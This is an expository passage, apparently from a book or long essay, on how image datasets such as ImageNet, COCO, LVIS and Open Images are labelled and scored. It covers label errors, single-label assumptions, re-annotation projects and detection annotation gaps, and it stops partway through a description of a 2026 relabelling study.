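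Developers can add an "other" class, but then they need pictures for it. Those pictures have nothing in common except that they don't belong in any other class, and nobody can collect examples of everything. Developers can also reject any answer whose probability falls below a threshold. This catches some unfamiliar pictures but misses those that score much higher for one class than for the rest.

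A closed list can work well if its designers know where people will use it. *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for mapping the planned landing site of the European rover Rosalind Franklin on Mars. The team designed 14 classes to cover every surface texture at the site, such as fractured bedrock and several kinds of wind-blown ripple. The system gives each pixel the closest class and has no "none of these" option. This is reasonable for that site, but other parts of Mars have large dark dunes, which don't fit any of the 14 classes.

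### How finely to divide

The Mars project's score rose from 74 to 92 percent when its 14 classes were reduced to five. Högberg and colleagues credit the rise to a newly trained classifier and call the figures accuracy. But according to Barrett and colleagues, both figures are average intersection over union, calculated on pixels, and both come from the final run of the model.

Merging classes can produce this jump even if the system's output stays the same. Suppose an area has 100 pixels of rugged bedrock and 100 of fractured bedrock, and the system mistakes 20 of each for the other. For each class, 80 pixels are correct out of the 120 that either the annotator or the system assigned to it, so the intersection over union is 0.67. If both classes become "bedrock", all 200 pixels are correct and the score is 1. Barrett and colleagues report that most of the confusion was within the broad groups,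 and grouping removes those errors. A list with the single class "ground" would also score 1, but it would be useless for telling types of terrain apart.

Barrett and colleagues also checked a sample of locations. They found 53 percent correct when they judged single pixels, 72 percent when they judged the landscape of the area as a whole, and 88 percent when they also grouped the classes. They suspect that the system struggled with surface types because many of these blend into one another, so any boundary between them is partly a matter of choice. The line that land-cover mappers in Mississippi drew at 75 percent pine was also partly a matter of choice.

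Even for planning a rover's route, it isn't obvious which list is better. The project's scientists separated small ripples from large ones because a rover could probably cross the small ones. The five groups keep that distinction but combine rugged bedrock with smoother bedrock, which a route planner may want to tell apart. For that planner, a map that gets the bedrock distinction right most of the time may be more useful than a nearly perfect map that leaves it out. Geologists may need other classes. *Self-Supervised Learning to Guide Scientifically Relevant Categorization of Martian Terrain Images* (2022) argues that they need "relevant and granular terrain classes", and proposes an algorithm that groups pictures by texture without a predefined list of classes. Someone would still have to decide which of the resulting groups mean anything to a geologist.

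Merging classes can also hide which cases are unknown. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a well-known dataset for testing classifiers, lists traits such as odour and cap colour for 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, based on a field guide. The guide sorted the species into definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and of unknown edibility and not recommended. *Mushroom* combines the last two classes. So when a classifier trained on it gives a mushroom a 90 percent probability of being "poisonous", that is the probability that the mushroom is either poisonous or of unknown edibility. Photographs labelled this way would have the same problem.

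Grouping mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, since eating a poisonous mushroom is a much worse mistake than leaving an edible one. But it's a bad choice for studying which traits go with poison, because an unknown number of the "poisonous" examples may be harmless. Högberg and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't preserve which mushrooms were the unknown ones. Nobody can split the merged class without going back to the guide. If the dataset's makers had kept three classes, anyone who wanted two could easily have merged them. In general, it's safer to record the finer classes if annotators can apply them reliably, and to merge them later.

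### What a photograph of a person can show

Many categories of people depend on facts that a camera doesn't record. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) asked large groups of raters whether machine-assigned labels fitted the pictures, and called a case ambiguous if no large majority agreed either way.

| Label | Pictures | Clearly yes | Clearly no | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
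| Coach | 215 | 9 | 19 | 187 (87%) |
| Teacher | 57 | 13 | 3 | 41 (72%) |
| Physician | 65 | 24 | 6 | 35 (54%) |
| Nurse | 45 | 19 | 3 | 23 (51%) |
| Athlete | 767 | 630 | 14 | 123 (16%) |
| Graduation | 55 | 49 | 3 | 3 (5%) |

Gowns and caps help identify a graduation, but a coach may look like anyone else standing near a playing field. The percentages of ambiguous pictures would be lower for ordinary images, because these came from a contest to find images that a machine had probably labelled wrongly. Categories other than roles can be ambiguous too, as 52 percent of the "bird" pictures were. A clearer definition of "bird" could settle whether a drawing of one counts, but no definition of "teacher" will help an annotator who can't tell whether the woman in the picture is one.

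The full ImageNet collection went much further. In the 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, the media scholar Crawford and the artist Paglen counted 2,833 classes of people, including nationalities, jobs and moral judgements such as "hypocrite" and "loser". One picture of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane had the label "snob". To show what such labels teach a machine, they trained a classifier on these classes alone and let the public upload photographs of themselves. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), the classifier labelled some people "woman" or "person", gave others oddly specific labels such as "microeconomist", and gave many people racist labels.

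The demonstration fairly tested the classes but provided little evidence about the classifiers in use at the time, most of which had learned from ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-1k has only three classes of people, which Wired (2019) lists as scuba diver, groom and baseball player. People in all three classes usually have distinctive clothing or equipment.

In 2019 the ImageNet team announced that it would remove half of the 1.5 million pictures in the person classes (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Crawford and Paglen welcomed this but doubted that such a technical fix would resolve the deeper issues. They have a point, because deleting every insult from the list would still leave inoffensive labels such as "microeconomist" that can't be judged from a picture.

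### Two genders

Crawford and Paglen also object that ImageNet divides adult bodies into only "male" and "female". A two-value gender label relies on all three assumptions: that nobody is both, that nobody is neither, and that a photograph shows which one a person is. Adding a third value would help with the first two, but annotators would still be guessing from hair, clothes and facial features.

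There is a reasonable case for using gender labels in audits, though it doesn't extend to products that tell users what gender they are. To find out whether a face detector misses women more often than men, an auditor has to know which faces belong to women. The best way is to ask the people pictured, but this is seldom possible with photographs gathered from the web. An auditor who has only annotators' guesses can still use them, but only as a record of how people perceive each face. That may be enough if the concern is that a system treats people differently according to how they look.

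### Posed faces and felt emotions

Crawford and Paglen's main example of emotion labels is JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions: happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear, anger and a neutral face. They note that the women were acting, and argue that the set is based on the assumptions that there are just six emotions plus a neutral state and that a person's expression has a fixed relationship to what she feels.

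Lyons (2020), who helped make JAFFE, rejects this account in a reply titled *Excavating “Excavating AI”*. Lyons and two colleagues took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive facial expressions, and did not train a classifier on them. They described the pictures as posed expressions, never as felt emotions, and included a file that warned users about the labels. Lyons also denies that using six expressions means believing there are only six emotions. A psychologist whom Crawford and Paglen cite against this research tradition used five expressions and a neutral face in her own experiments, and nobody concludes from this that she believes there are only five emotions.

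This is a good defence of the original labels. The researchers knew when a woman had been asked to look angry, and a list of seven poses doesn't have to be complete to be useful in an experiment. The defence is weaker for the dataset's later use in computer vision. Lyons says that researchers in that field widely used JAFFE to train and compare classifiers, mostly in academic studies that were never fit for real-world use, and doubts that many of them had thought much about the psychology of emotion. During the first such project, Lyons had to stop a co-author from claiming that their network recognised expressions better than people do.

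Both sides could accept that a classifier with a perfect score on JAFFE has learned to tell seven poses apart. Nobody could use JAFFE to measure how well the classifier detects anger, because the dataset doesn't record whether any of the women was angry. When used on strangers, the classifier also has to assign one of its seven labels to every face, even if the person is bored, in pain or pretending.

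## One label for a picture that holds several objects

The label on an ImageNet-1k picture usually records what the ImageNet team was searching for when it found the picture. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), the team queried several search engines in several languages for each class, using the class name and its synonyms and adding the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"). Any picture that came up in a search for whippets had "whippet" as its proposed label. The team then showed crowd workers a grid of these pictures with a description of the class and asked them to select every picture that contained a whippet. Several workers saw each grid, and the team kept the pictures that a large enough majority selected.

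The workers had instructions to ignore clutter, so a picture could pass even if the whippet was a minor part of it. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labeled "picket fence". The fence is in the background, behind a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown, which all have their own classes.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the organisers of the ImageNet competition checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found only 5 labelling errors. But they presumably asked the same question as the crowd workers, which was whether the labelled object was in the picture. The label "picket fence" would then count as correct even if the fence was only in the background.

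The question was also leading. Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers about other plausible classes too, and for nearly 40 percent of the pictures, the workers confirmed another class at least as often as the ImageNet label. They sometimes confirmed as many as ten classes for a picture in which they saw only one object. They chose far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side and had to pick one for the main object. The original workers never had that choice, so if several labels would have passed, the picture got the one from the search query that found it.

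### How the assumption enters the model and the score

A classifier with a softmax output divides a total probability of 1 among its classes. If a picture shows a desk and a keyboard, the classifier can't give both a probability above 0.5. Training makes this worse, because the loss pushes down the probability of "keyboard" each time the recorded label is "desk", even though the keyboard is in plain view. At test time, top-1 accuracy likewise counts only the recorded label as correct.

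Suppose that 100 pictures each show a desk and a keyboard, and that the dataset labels 60 of them "desk" and 40 "keyboard". Suppose also that the label can't be predicted from the picture. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 0.6 and "keyboard" 0.4, so its top answer is always "desk". It scores 60 percent, and no other classifier could be expected to do better. Yet every answer names an object in the picture, so the score would be 100 percent if any object present counted as correct. A classifier that picked one of the two objects at random would also score 100 percent under that rule, but only 50 percent under the usual one.

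Now suppose the pictures do contain a hint about the label, because searches for keyboards return more close-ups. Of 50 close-ups, 35 have the label "keyboard", and of 50 wider shots, 45 have the label "desk". A classifier that answers "keyboard" for close-ups and "desk" for wider shots scores 80 percent. As with "laptop" and "notebook", it may only have learned a pattern specific to this dataset. A more favourable description of the same behaviour is that it has learned to name the main object, and it is hard to tell from the score alone which description is right.

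Developers can remove the constraint on the output by replacing softmax with a separate *sigmoid* for each class:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}.$$

Each probability now depends only on that class's own raw score, so "desk" and "keyboard" can both get 0.95. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) tried this on ResNet-50, a standard network, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* Top-1 accuracy rose from 76.0 to 76.3 percent with 90 passes through the training pictures, and from 76.9 to 77.8 percent with 270. The gains were small, probably because every training picture labeled "desk" still counts as having no keyboard. When Beyer and colleagues also dropped the roughly 10 percent of training pictures whose labels didn't match a strong classifier's predictions, and trained for 900 passes, accuracy reached 78.5 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for the ordinary version after the same number of passes.

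The competition's organisers knew about the problem from the start. The 2012 ImageNet rules let a program give five answers per picture, so that it would not be penalised for naming an object that was present but missing from the labels. This measure, called *top-5 accuracy*, makes other pictures too easy. Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet-1k has five classes of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be certain to include the right one. Across the 72 models they tested, top-1 accuracy was typically 8.9 percentage points lower than the share of answers that people judged correct, and top-5 accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher.

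### What people found when they looked again

Researchers who wanted better labels couldn't ask annotators to keep 1,000 classes in mind, so most had existing models propose labels and people judge them. Tsipras and colleagues did this for 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. They pooled the original label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 candidates per picture, and had workers narrow these down. Other workers then picked one label for each object and identified the main object.

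Tsipras and colleagues found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of the pictures, or 21.6 percent. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was something other than what the label named. Models scored about 10 points lower on pictures with several objects than on others, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object in the picture as correct. So the lower scores came mostly from the scoring rule, and cluttered scenes were not much harder for the models.

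Beyer and colleagues checked the labels on all 50,000 validation pictures. They used six models to propose labels and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. Five raters judged each of the remaining 24,889 pictures, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight candidate labels at a time. A statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels on 46,837 pictures. The other 3,163 pictures have no label.

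The original labels score 90.02 percent when graded against ReaL as if they were a model's answers. Two classifiers of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at about 90.5 percent. By this measure, they described the pictures better than the labels used to grade them. Progress had also become harder to interpret. A one-point gain on the original labels went with a 0.86-point gain on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only a 0.51-point gain among the stronger half.

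Shankar and colleagues relied on a few well-trained people instead of a crowd. Three of them spent three months reviewing the 182,597 different top answers that the 72 models had given for 20,000 validation pictures and 20,683 pictures from ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set that other researchers had collected by the same method. The reviewers found that 18.2 percent of the validation pictures had more than one correct label.

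After training, five of them also labelled 2,000 pictures themselves, half from each test set, choosing from all 1,000 classes. On the ImageNet pictures, with any valid label accepted, the best person got 97.3 percent right and the best model 95.5 percent. Grading the human answers required another round of review, because people had named things that no model had proposed. The reviewers added labels to 531 of the 2,000 pictures. This is good evidence that labels proposed by models are incomplete, even with 72 models.

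By 2022 models made few enough errors for people to inspect every one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five experts review the 676 apparent mistakes of a network that scored 96.3 percent on the labels of Shankar and colleagues. The experts decided that 298 of them, or 44 percent, were not clear mistakes. The network had labelled one yellow car "taxi", though only its colour suggested it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

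With these corrections, the network's accuracy rose to 97.9 percent. But the experts had reviewed only answers that counted as wrong, so their review could hardly have lowered the score. Some answers that counted as right may have been wrong. The experts rated about 41 percent of the remaining errors as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong.

### How much of the gap on a second test set is real?

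In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue that scoring with a single label causes much of the drop in accuracy that models consistently show between the original ImageNet validation set and ImageNetV2. Many researchers had taken the drop as a sign that models generalise poorly even to very similar pictures. Across the 315 models they tested, top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When they accepted any valid label, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and it was below one point for 78 models. They attribute this to ImageNetV2's larger share of pictures with several valid labels, which they put at 48 percent, against 16 percent in the original.

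But these two shares come from different annotation projects. Anzaku and colleagues used ReaL labels for the original pictures and their own for the newer ones. If their annotators were more thorough than ReaL's, they would have found more labels on the newer pictures, and that alone would shrink the accuracy gap. Shankar and colleagues labelled both sets in the same way. Their shares, which Anzaku and colleagues quote from samples of 1,000 pictures each, are much closer, at 30.0 and 34.4 percent. With those labels, models still lost 5 to 8 points on the newer set, while the five people stayed within one point of their scores on the original set. Single-label scoring probably exaggerates the accuracy gap, but it doesn't seem to account for most of it.

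A second experiment by Anzaku and colleagues is more convincing. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted between two and nine of them onto a black background, so that a model couldn't infer a keyboard from a desk. If a picture had $k$ labels, they took the model's $k$ most likely classes as its answer. Models trained with one label per picture could often rank several of the objects near the top. The models that did this best were not those with the highest top-1 accuracy. The one that came third ranked 56th of the 315 by top-1 accuracy, and it belongs to a family of models that train with a separate label for each patch of a picture.

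### ReImageNet

ReImageNet is the most thorough re-annotation so far. Volkov and colleagues hired and trained seven annotators, who drew a box around each object and gave it every label that fitted. They labelled related classes together, such as all the birds. Before labelling a group, they looked at what its pictures showed and wrote a working definition of each class. While labelling, they could see a detector's suggested boxes and the 20 most likely classes according to OpenCLIP.

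About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. This figure evidently includes the 3.8 percent of pictures with no valid class. Another 4,150 pictures, or 8.3 percent, have a valid class other than the one recorded. One of these shows a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper". The team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to a non-expert.

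The organisers' check found far fewer errors, 5 in 1,500. Different pictures can't explain much of the gap, since both sets came from the same process. A checker who sees the snake next to the name "Saharan horned viper" has no reason to object. Volkov and colleagues also suggest that their stricter class definitions may exclude labels that earlier projects accepted, so some of the 12 percent may be disagreements about what a class means. Their annotators aren't wildlife experts either, and probably made a few errors too.

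The share of pictures with more than one label is 33.3 percent, higher than in any of the earlier projects.

| Project | Pictures | Candidate labels came from | Pictures with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | Six models, with half the pictures not reviewed by people | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | First answers of 72 models | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Top five answers of ten models | 21.6% |
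| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Annotators, with suggestions from models | 33.3% |

(Volkov and colleagues also list a share of 11.0 percent from a 2021 project by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller. That project covered 5,440 pictures that an algorithm had flagged as possible errors, so its share says little about ImageNet-1k as a whole.)

The figures differ mainly because a label nobody proposes can't be counted. A model that has learned to give one answer per picture is unlikely to propose the T-shirt on a person holding a guitar. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to having first labelled every object they could find. They also gave some single objects two labels, such as "cardigan" and "wool", but this accounts for only a small part of the total, because more than nine in ten of their multi-label pictures have at least two boxes with different labels.

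Volkov and colleagues gave up on labelling every object because the labels depended on how hard annotators searched. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, for example, annotators who zoomed in could find a minivan and its wheels, and so add the label "car wheel". Such objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and people recognised them more from their surroundings than from their appearance. The team changed the rule to cover objects that stand out on first viewing, roughly those a person notices within five seconds. This is a sensible compromise, but it still relies on judgement, and the team acknowledges that annotators differ over what they notice. Any figure for the share of multi-label pictures therefore depends on the rule for which objects count.

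Other questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, came up so often that the team introduced *attributes*, which are tags on a box. Annotators label the toy as a gun and add "rendition", a tag for toys, drawings, sculptures and other likenesses. An object seen in a mirror or in water gets its usual label plus "reflection". If a picture shows five or more objects of the same class, annotators may draw one box around them all and tag it "crowd", which saves work but means that nobody can use those pictures to test counting. Another tag marks objects that people can identify only by reading text.

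The attributes let researchers study each kind of picture separately. On pictures with a single label, every model did worse when the object was a rendition. EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, lost 9.8 points, while GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, lost 2.3. When recognising the object required reading text, EfficientNetV2 lost 6.7 points and GPT-5.4 gained 9.5.

### Why the new labels help some models more than others

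Volkov and colleagues scored the same answers against the old and the new labels, leaving out pictures with no valid class. Under the new labels, an answer is correct if it matches any label on the picture.

| Model | Source of its training labels or text | Old labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Web-scale text and images | 70.95 | 77.04 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Web-scale text and images | 69.48 | 74.87 | 5.39 |
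| GPT-5.4 | Web-scale text and images | 72.54 | 77.64 | 5.10 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Captioned web pictures | 86.74 | 88.99 | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Compares pictures with ImageNet-1k's labelled ones | 86.49 | 87.69 | 1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | 1.16 |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels, after other training | 91.33 | 91.38 | 0.05 |

An obvious interpretation is that supervised classifiers had learned patterns specific to the old labels. Their training pictures came from the same kind of search, so they could learn which of several objects the label usually names, and even which labeling mistakes are common. This would have improved their scores on the old labels but not on the new ones. A multimodal language model is much less likely to have learned such patterns, such as labeling a picture of a wedding "picket fence".

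A model that starts at 91 percent has less room to improve than one that starts at 71 percent. This must explain part of the difference in gains, but it can't explain all of it. SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 started within 0.6 points of one another, yet SigLIP 2, the only one of the three that doesn't use ImageNet's labels, gained almost twice as much as the others.

The figures for EVA-02 also show that wrong labels affected its answers more than its score. EVA-02 matched the old label on about 43,940 pictures. On the pictures where the old label is still valid, it gave about 42,570 answers that are correct under the new labels, including every match on those pictures. So at least 1,370 of its matches were on the 4,150 pictures where the old label is wrong. On at least about a third of those pictures, then, it gave the same wrong answer as the dataset. It lost these points under the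 new labels but gained about as many elsewhere, so its score changed little.

This fits the idea of learned habits but doesn't prove it. A classifier and an annotator can both mistake a sidewinder for a viper because the two snakes look alike. In other cases, the new label may be the wrong one.

Two of the 2020 studies tested for learned habits more directly. In one, Beyer and colleagues compared real models with a hypothetical unbiased model that picks at random from a picture's valid labels. If picture $i$ has $n_i$ valid labels, the unbiased model matches the original label with probability $1/n_i$. For the class "desktop computer", whose pictures nearly always show a monitor and a keyboard as well, it would match 29.9 percent of the time. Noisy Student matched 71.1 percent of the time. The best models also beat the unbiased model across 253 such classes taken together, which is stronger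 evidence because a model could do well on one class by always predicting "desktop computer" and do badly on "monitor" as a result.

Even so, a model could beat a random picker just by naming the main object, if the original label usually names it too. The 650 pictures on which workers chose a main object different from the label are a better test. Tsipras and colleagues found that models still matched the label on these much more often than random picking would. For example, workers generally saw the military uniform as the main object in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet), but models predicted "pickelhaube". The models may have learned that such pictures tend to come from searches for the helmet. But a person asked what is special about the picture might also mention the helmet.

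A third explanation for the uneven gains is that the annotators saw predictions from OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, as SigLIP 2 did. In a second phase, which is still under way, they also see predictions from multimodal language models. If the annotators tend to accept suggestions, the new labels will favour models that resemble the ones making the suggestions. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may influence the annotators, though the annotators don't know which model made them.

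An earlier stage of the project suggests how much this could matter. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes, mostly leaving out wild animals that only experts can tell apart. When the new labels for a picture didn't include the old one, annotators looked at the picture again alongside an answer from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On about half of the pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with their first labels, the annotators replaced their label with its answer or added it. GPT-4o's accuracy on all the re-examined pictures rose from 34 to 55 percent. Its answers may have corrected real mistakes, the annotators may have been too easily persuaded, or both. A comparison with new labels from annotators who saw no predictions would settle the question, but nobody has published one yet.

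The suggestions can't explain all of the gains, though. GPT-4o's main gain from the new labels, 6.0 points, appears to predate this second look. PaliGemma 2, a weaker multimodal model, gained 10.8 points, and EVA-02 lost 0.1. These gains are also somewhat inflated because Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct when a picture had no valid label, which was the case for 4.3 percent of their pictures. A model that had missed the old label on all of those pictures would gain 4.3 points without having recognised anything. ReImageNet's figures exclude such pictures, so they aren't inflated in this way.

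Supervised classifiers still lead on the new labels. EVA-02 was 18.8 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on the old labels and is 13.7 points ahead on the new ones. The order reverses only on pictures whose old label is wrong. Among those with one valid label, GPT-5.4 gets 46 percent right and EVA-02 gets 36 percent.

### The way the question is asked

Part of the remaining difference may come from how researchers turn a multimodal model's answer into one of 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, the model named the object freely, and a text-comparison model matched its answer to the class name closest in meaning. In the second, the model chose from all 1,000 class names. In the third, it chose from four options, one of which was correct.

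The choice of test method affected scores more than the new labels did. On a sample of 625 pictures with the old labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6 percent when the three wrong options were random classes, 90.7 percent when they were classes that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 percent when it had to choose from the full list of classes. A multiple-choice score close to 100 percent is therefore very weak evidence of how a model would do on the original task.

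The full list causes a different problem, since models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on it. LLaVA-OneVision did so on 27 percent of the pictures. On the old labels, it scored 43.4 percent when those answers counted as wrong, 52.7 percent when they were matched to the nearest class name, and 62.0 percent when the model could answer freely. GPT-4o did better with the list (76.4 percent) than without it (70.9 percent). Volkov and colleagues let all their multimodal models answer freely, so GPT-5.4 might have come closer to EVA-02 if it had seen the list.

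### Cutting the objects out

Drawing a box around each object lets researchers test whether a model recognises the object without the rest of the scene. Volkov and colleagues cut out all 96,051 boxes and treated each one as a separate picture. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4 percent on whole pictures to 58.0 percent on these crops. SigLIP 2 fell from 89.0 to 71.4 percent, and Gemma 4 from 75.4 to 59.7 percent, slightly ahead of EVA-02 on the crops.

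EVA-02 may depend on the background to some extent to recognise objects, but tight crops also look unlike anything it trained on, and many of them show small objects enlarged from a few pixels. Volkov and colleagues give the unfamiliar framing as the likely cause of its poorer performance on crops. They also write that multimodal language models are much more robust to cropping, but they tested only one, Gemma 4.

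A fairer version of the test extends each crop as far as possible in every direction without touching another box. The resulting 38,628 pictures each contain one labelled object and keep, on average, 82 percent of the original area. EVA-02 scored 77.8 percent on them, SigLIP 2 78.9 percent and Gemma 4 65.8 percent. EVA-02 therefore no longer leads SigLIP 2, as it did on whole pictures, but its lead over Gemma 4 is still large, at 12 percentage points.

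### Is it too easy if any object counts?

The new scoring rule may be too lenient. If a picture shows a desk, a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, a model can name whichever is easiest to recognise and miss the other three. The rule therefore no longer measures whether a model can recognise the harder objects or tell which one matters. A random guess would still be right only 4 times in 1,000, even with four valid labels.

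Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changes with the number of labels per picture. EVA-02 scored 91.5 percent on pictures with one label and 92.3 percent on those with six or more, while GPT-5.4 scored 77.9 and 79.0 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't answer the objection. Volkov and colleagues note that pictures with many labels tend to be complicated scenes, so the extra difficulty may be cancelling out the advantage of having more correct answers.

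The simplest solution is to keep the old rule of one right answer but apply it only to the 31,448 pictures that have exactly one label under the new annotation. On these, EVA-02 still leads GPT-5.4 by 91.5 to 77.9 percent. The extended crops make it possible to apply the same rule to objects in busier scenes.

Another approach is to specify which object a model should name. ReImageNet has a tag, "dominant", for objects that a person notices immediately. These aren't always the largest objects, so a small hockey puck can be dominant, while a doormat that fills most of the frame may not be. Volkov and colleagues scored models on multi-label pictures whose dominant objects all had the same label. Gemma 4 got 82.0 percent, GPT-5.4 79.6 percent, EVA-02 74.3 percent and EfficientNetV2 63.2 percent. Two multimodal models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4, beat the best supervised classifier, EVA-02, possibly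 because they are better at picking out what people consider the subject of a picture. But the third multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, got only 67.8 percent. Only 323 pictures met the condition, so a score can easily be off by 5 points in either direction, and the order of the closer models could change once the annotators have tagged more pictures.

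## Marking every object in a scene

An object detector can draw a box around each object in a picture, so it doesn't have to choose which one to name. But whoever makes the reference answers has to decide what counts as one object, how small or hidden an object can be and still get a box, and how to label a shelf of 200 books. They also have to decide what a missing box means. The object may be absent from the picture, or the annotators may have overlooked it or never looked for it.

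### How COCO's workers found objects

COCO, the collection of everyday scenes that supplied half the pictures in the saliency dataset SOC, has labels for 80 classes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, had planned 91. They dropped shoes, hats and eyeglasses because pictures contained too many of them, and mirrors, windows and doors because these were ambiguous and hard to label. They also left out "stuff" such as sky and grass, which has no clear boundaries. Crowd workers labelled the pictures in three stages:

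1. Eight workers looked at each picture and dragged an icon onto one example of every class they saw. A class counted as present if any of the eight had marked it.
2. Eight workers put a cross on every object of each of those classes, up to ten per class.
3. One worker traced the outline of each object. Three to five others checked the outline, and poor ones went back for another attempt.

If a picture in COCO had many more than ten objects of one class, such as a truckload of bananas, workers outlined 10 to 15 of them and marked the rest as a single "crowd" region. Detections in these regions don't affect a detector's score.

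Lin and colleagues argued that eight workers would hardly ever miss a class. If each worker has a 50 percent chance of marking a class, the chance that all eight miss it is $0.5^8$, or about 0.4 percent. They estimated that the workers found over 99 percent of the classes present. But if each worker has only a 10 percent chance of noticing a class, the chance that all eight miss it is $0.9^8$, or 43 percent. The estimate also covers classes rather than individual objects, and finding one carrot in a picture is much easier than finding all 20.

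### Regions and classes that nobody checked

KITTI, a 2012 dataset of street scenes for self-driving car research, marks parts of its images as "don't care" regions. Annotators labelled no objects in these regions, and the scoring ignores detections there. A COCO crowd region is labelled with the class it contains, but a "don't care" region may contain objects of any class or no objects at all.

Nobody can check every picture for every class when there are thousands of classes. In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) had classifiers propose labels from a list of 19,794 classes, and people then confirmed or rejected each proposal. The labels for each picture therefore record some classes as present or absent, but leave most unknown.

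Annotators then drew boxes for 600 of the classes. They were to draw the smallest box that contains all visible parts of the object, but this rule doesn't settle whether a camera includes its strap or a fountain includes its water. In some parts of the world, annotators took "human hand" to include the whole arm. So the team drew two example boxes for each class and showed them to annotators before each session. Annotators could also draw one box around five or more heavily overlapping objects and mark it as a group.

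Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) designed their dataset, *LVIS*, around the scoring rule. They set out to relabel COCO's pictures with more than 1,000 classes, many of which overlap. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer, so if its only label is "toy", a detector that answers "deer" loses a point for a correct answer. For each class $c$, they therefore defined two sets of pictures. Annotators marked every object of the class in the positive set $P_c$ and confirmed that there were none in the negative set $N_c$. A detection of class $c$ counts only on pictures in $P_c \cup N_c$, so answering "deer" on a picture that nobody checked for deer has no effect on the score. Developers don't know which test pictures belong to which sets, so their detectors have to look for every class in every picture.

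Even in the positive sets, annotators couldn't always mark every object, and in about 9 percent of cases they flagged a picture as incomplete for the class. On those pictures, extra detections don't count as false alarms, but missing a labelled object still counts against the detector. This is a fair way to score detectors on partial labels. Its main weakness is that the result for a rare class may depend on only a few pictures.

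### What a gap does to the score

Suppose a street scene contains 10 cars and annotators labelled 7 of them. A detector finds 9 cars, including 6 of the labelled ones, and raises no false alarms.

| Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The 7 labelled cars | 6/9 = 67% | 6/7 = 86% |
| All 10 cars | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% |

A second detector finds only the same 6 labelled cars. Against the labels, it has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 86 percent, so it looks better than the first. Against all the cars in the scene, its recall is only 60 percent.

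If the three unlabelled cars were in a "don't care" region, each detector would score 100 and 86 percent. This is fairer to the first detector, but it still gets no credit for finding the three extra cars.

### What a detector learns about unmarked objects

Training usually treats any part of an image outside the labelled boxes as background. A detector that correctly finds an unlabelled car therefore has a higher loss than one that ignores it.

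Suppose annotators labelled 40 percent of the distant cars in the training pictures, and the labelled and unlabelled ones look alike. As with a classifier, the loss is lowest when the detector's confidence matches the share of such objects that are labelled, so the ideal detector would give every distant car a confidence of 0.4, even one that is clearly a car. If the developers keep only detections above 0.5, the detector reports no distant cars.

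Annotators miss small, distant and partly hidden objects far more often than others, so the detector learns to treat them as background. If annotators missed cars at random, the detector would be less confident about all cars, and lowering the confidence threshold would largely fix the problem.

Developers can avoid this by leaving unchecked regions out of the loss, so that the detector learns nothing from them instead of learning something false. Kuznetsova and colleagues recommend using their confirmed absences because these give a model reliable examples of what a class is not.

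### Four datasets labelled again

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how large the gaps are. They had annotators relabel COCO's 5,000 validation pictures and all or part of three other datasets: KITTI, Cityscapes (also street scenes) and Pascal VOC (everyday scenes with 20 classes). The work had three stages:

1. For each picture and class, three annotators in turn put a point on every object that might belong to the class, including doubtful ones. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing.
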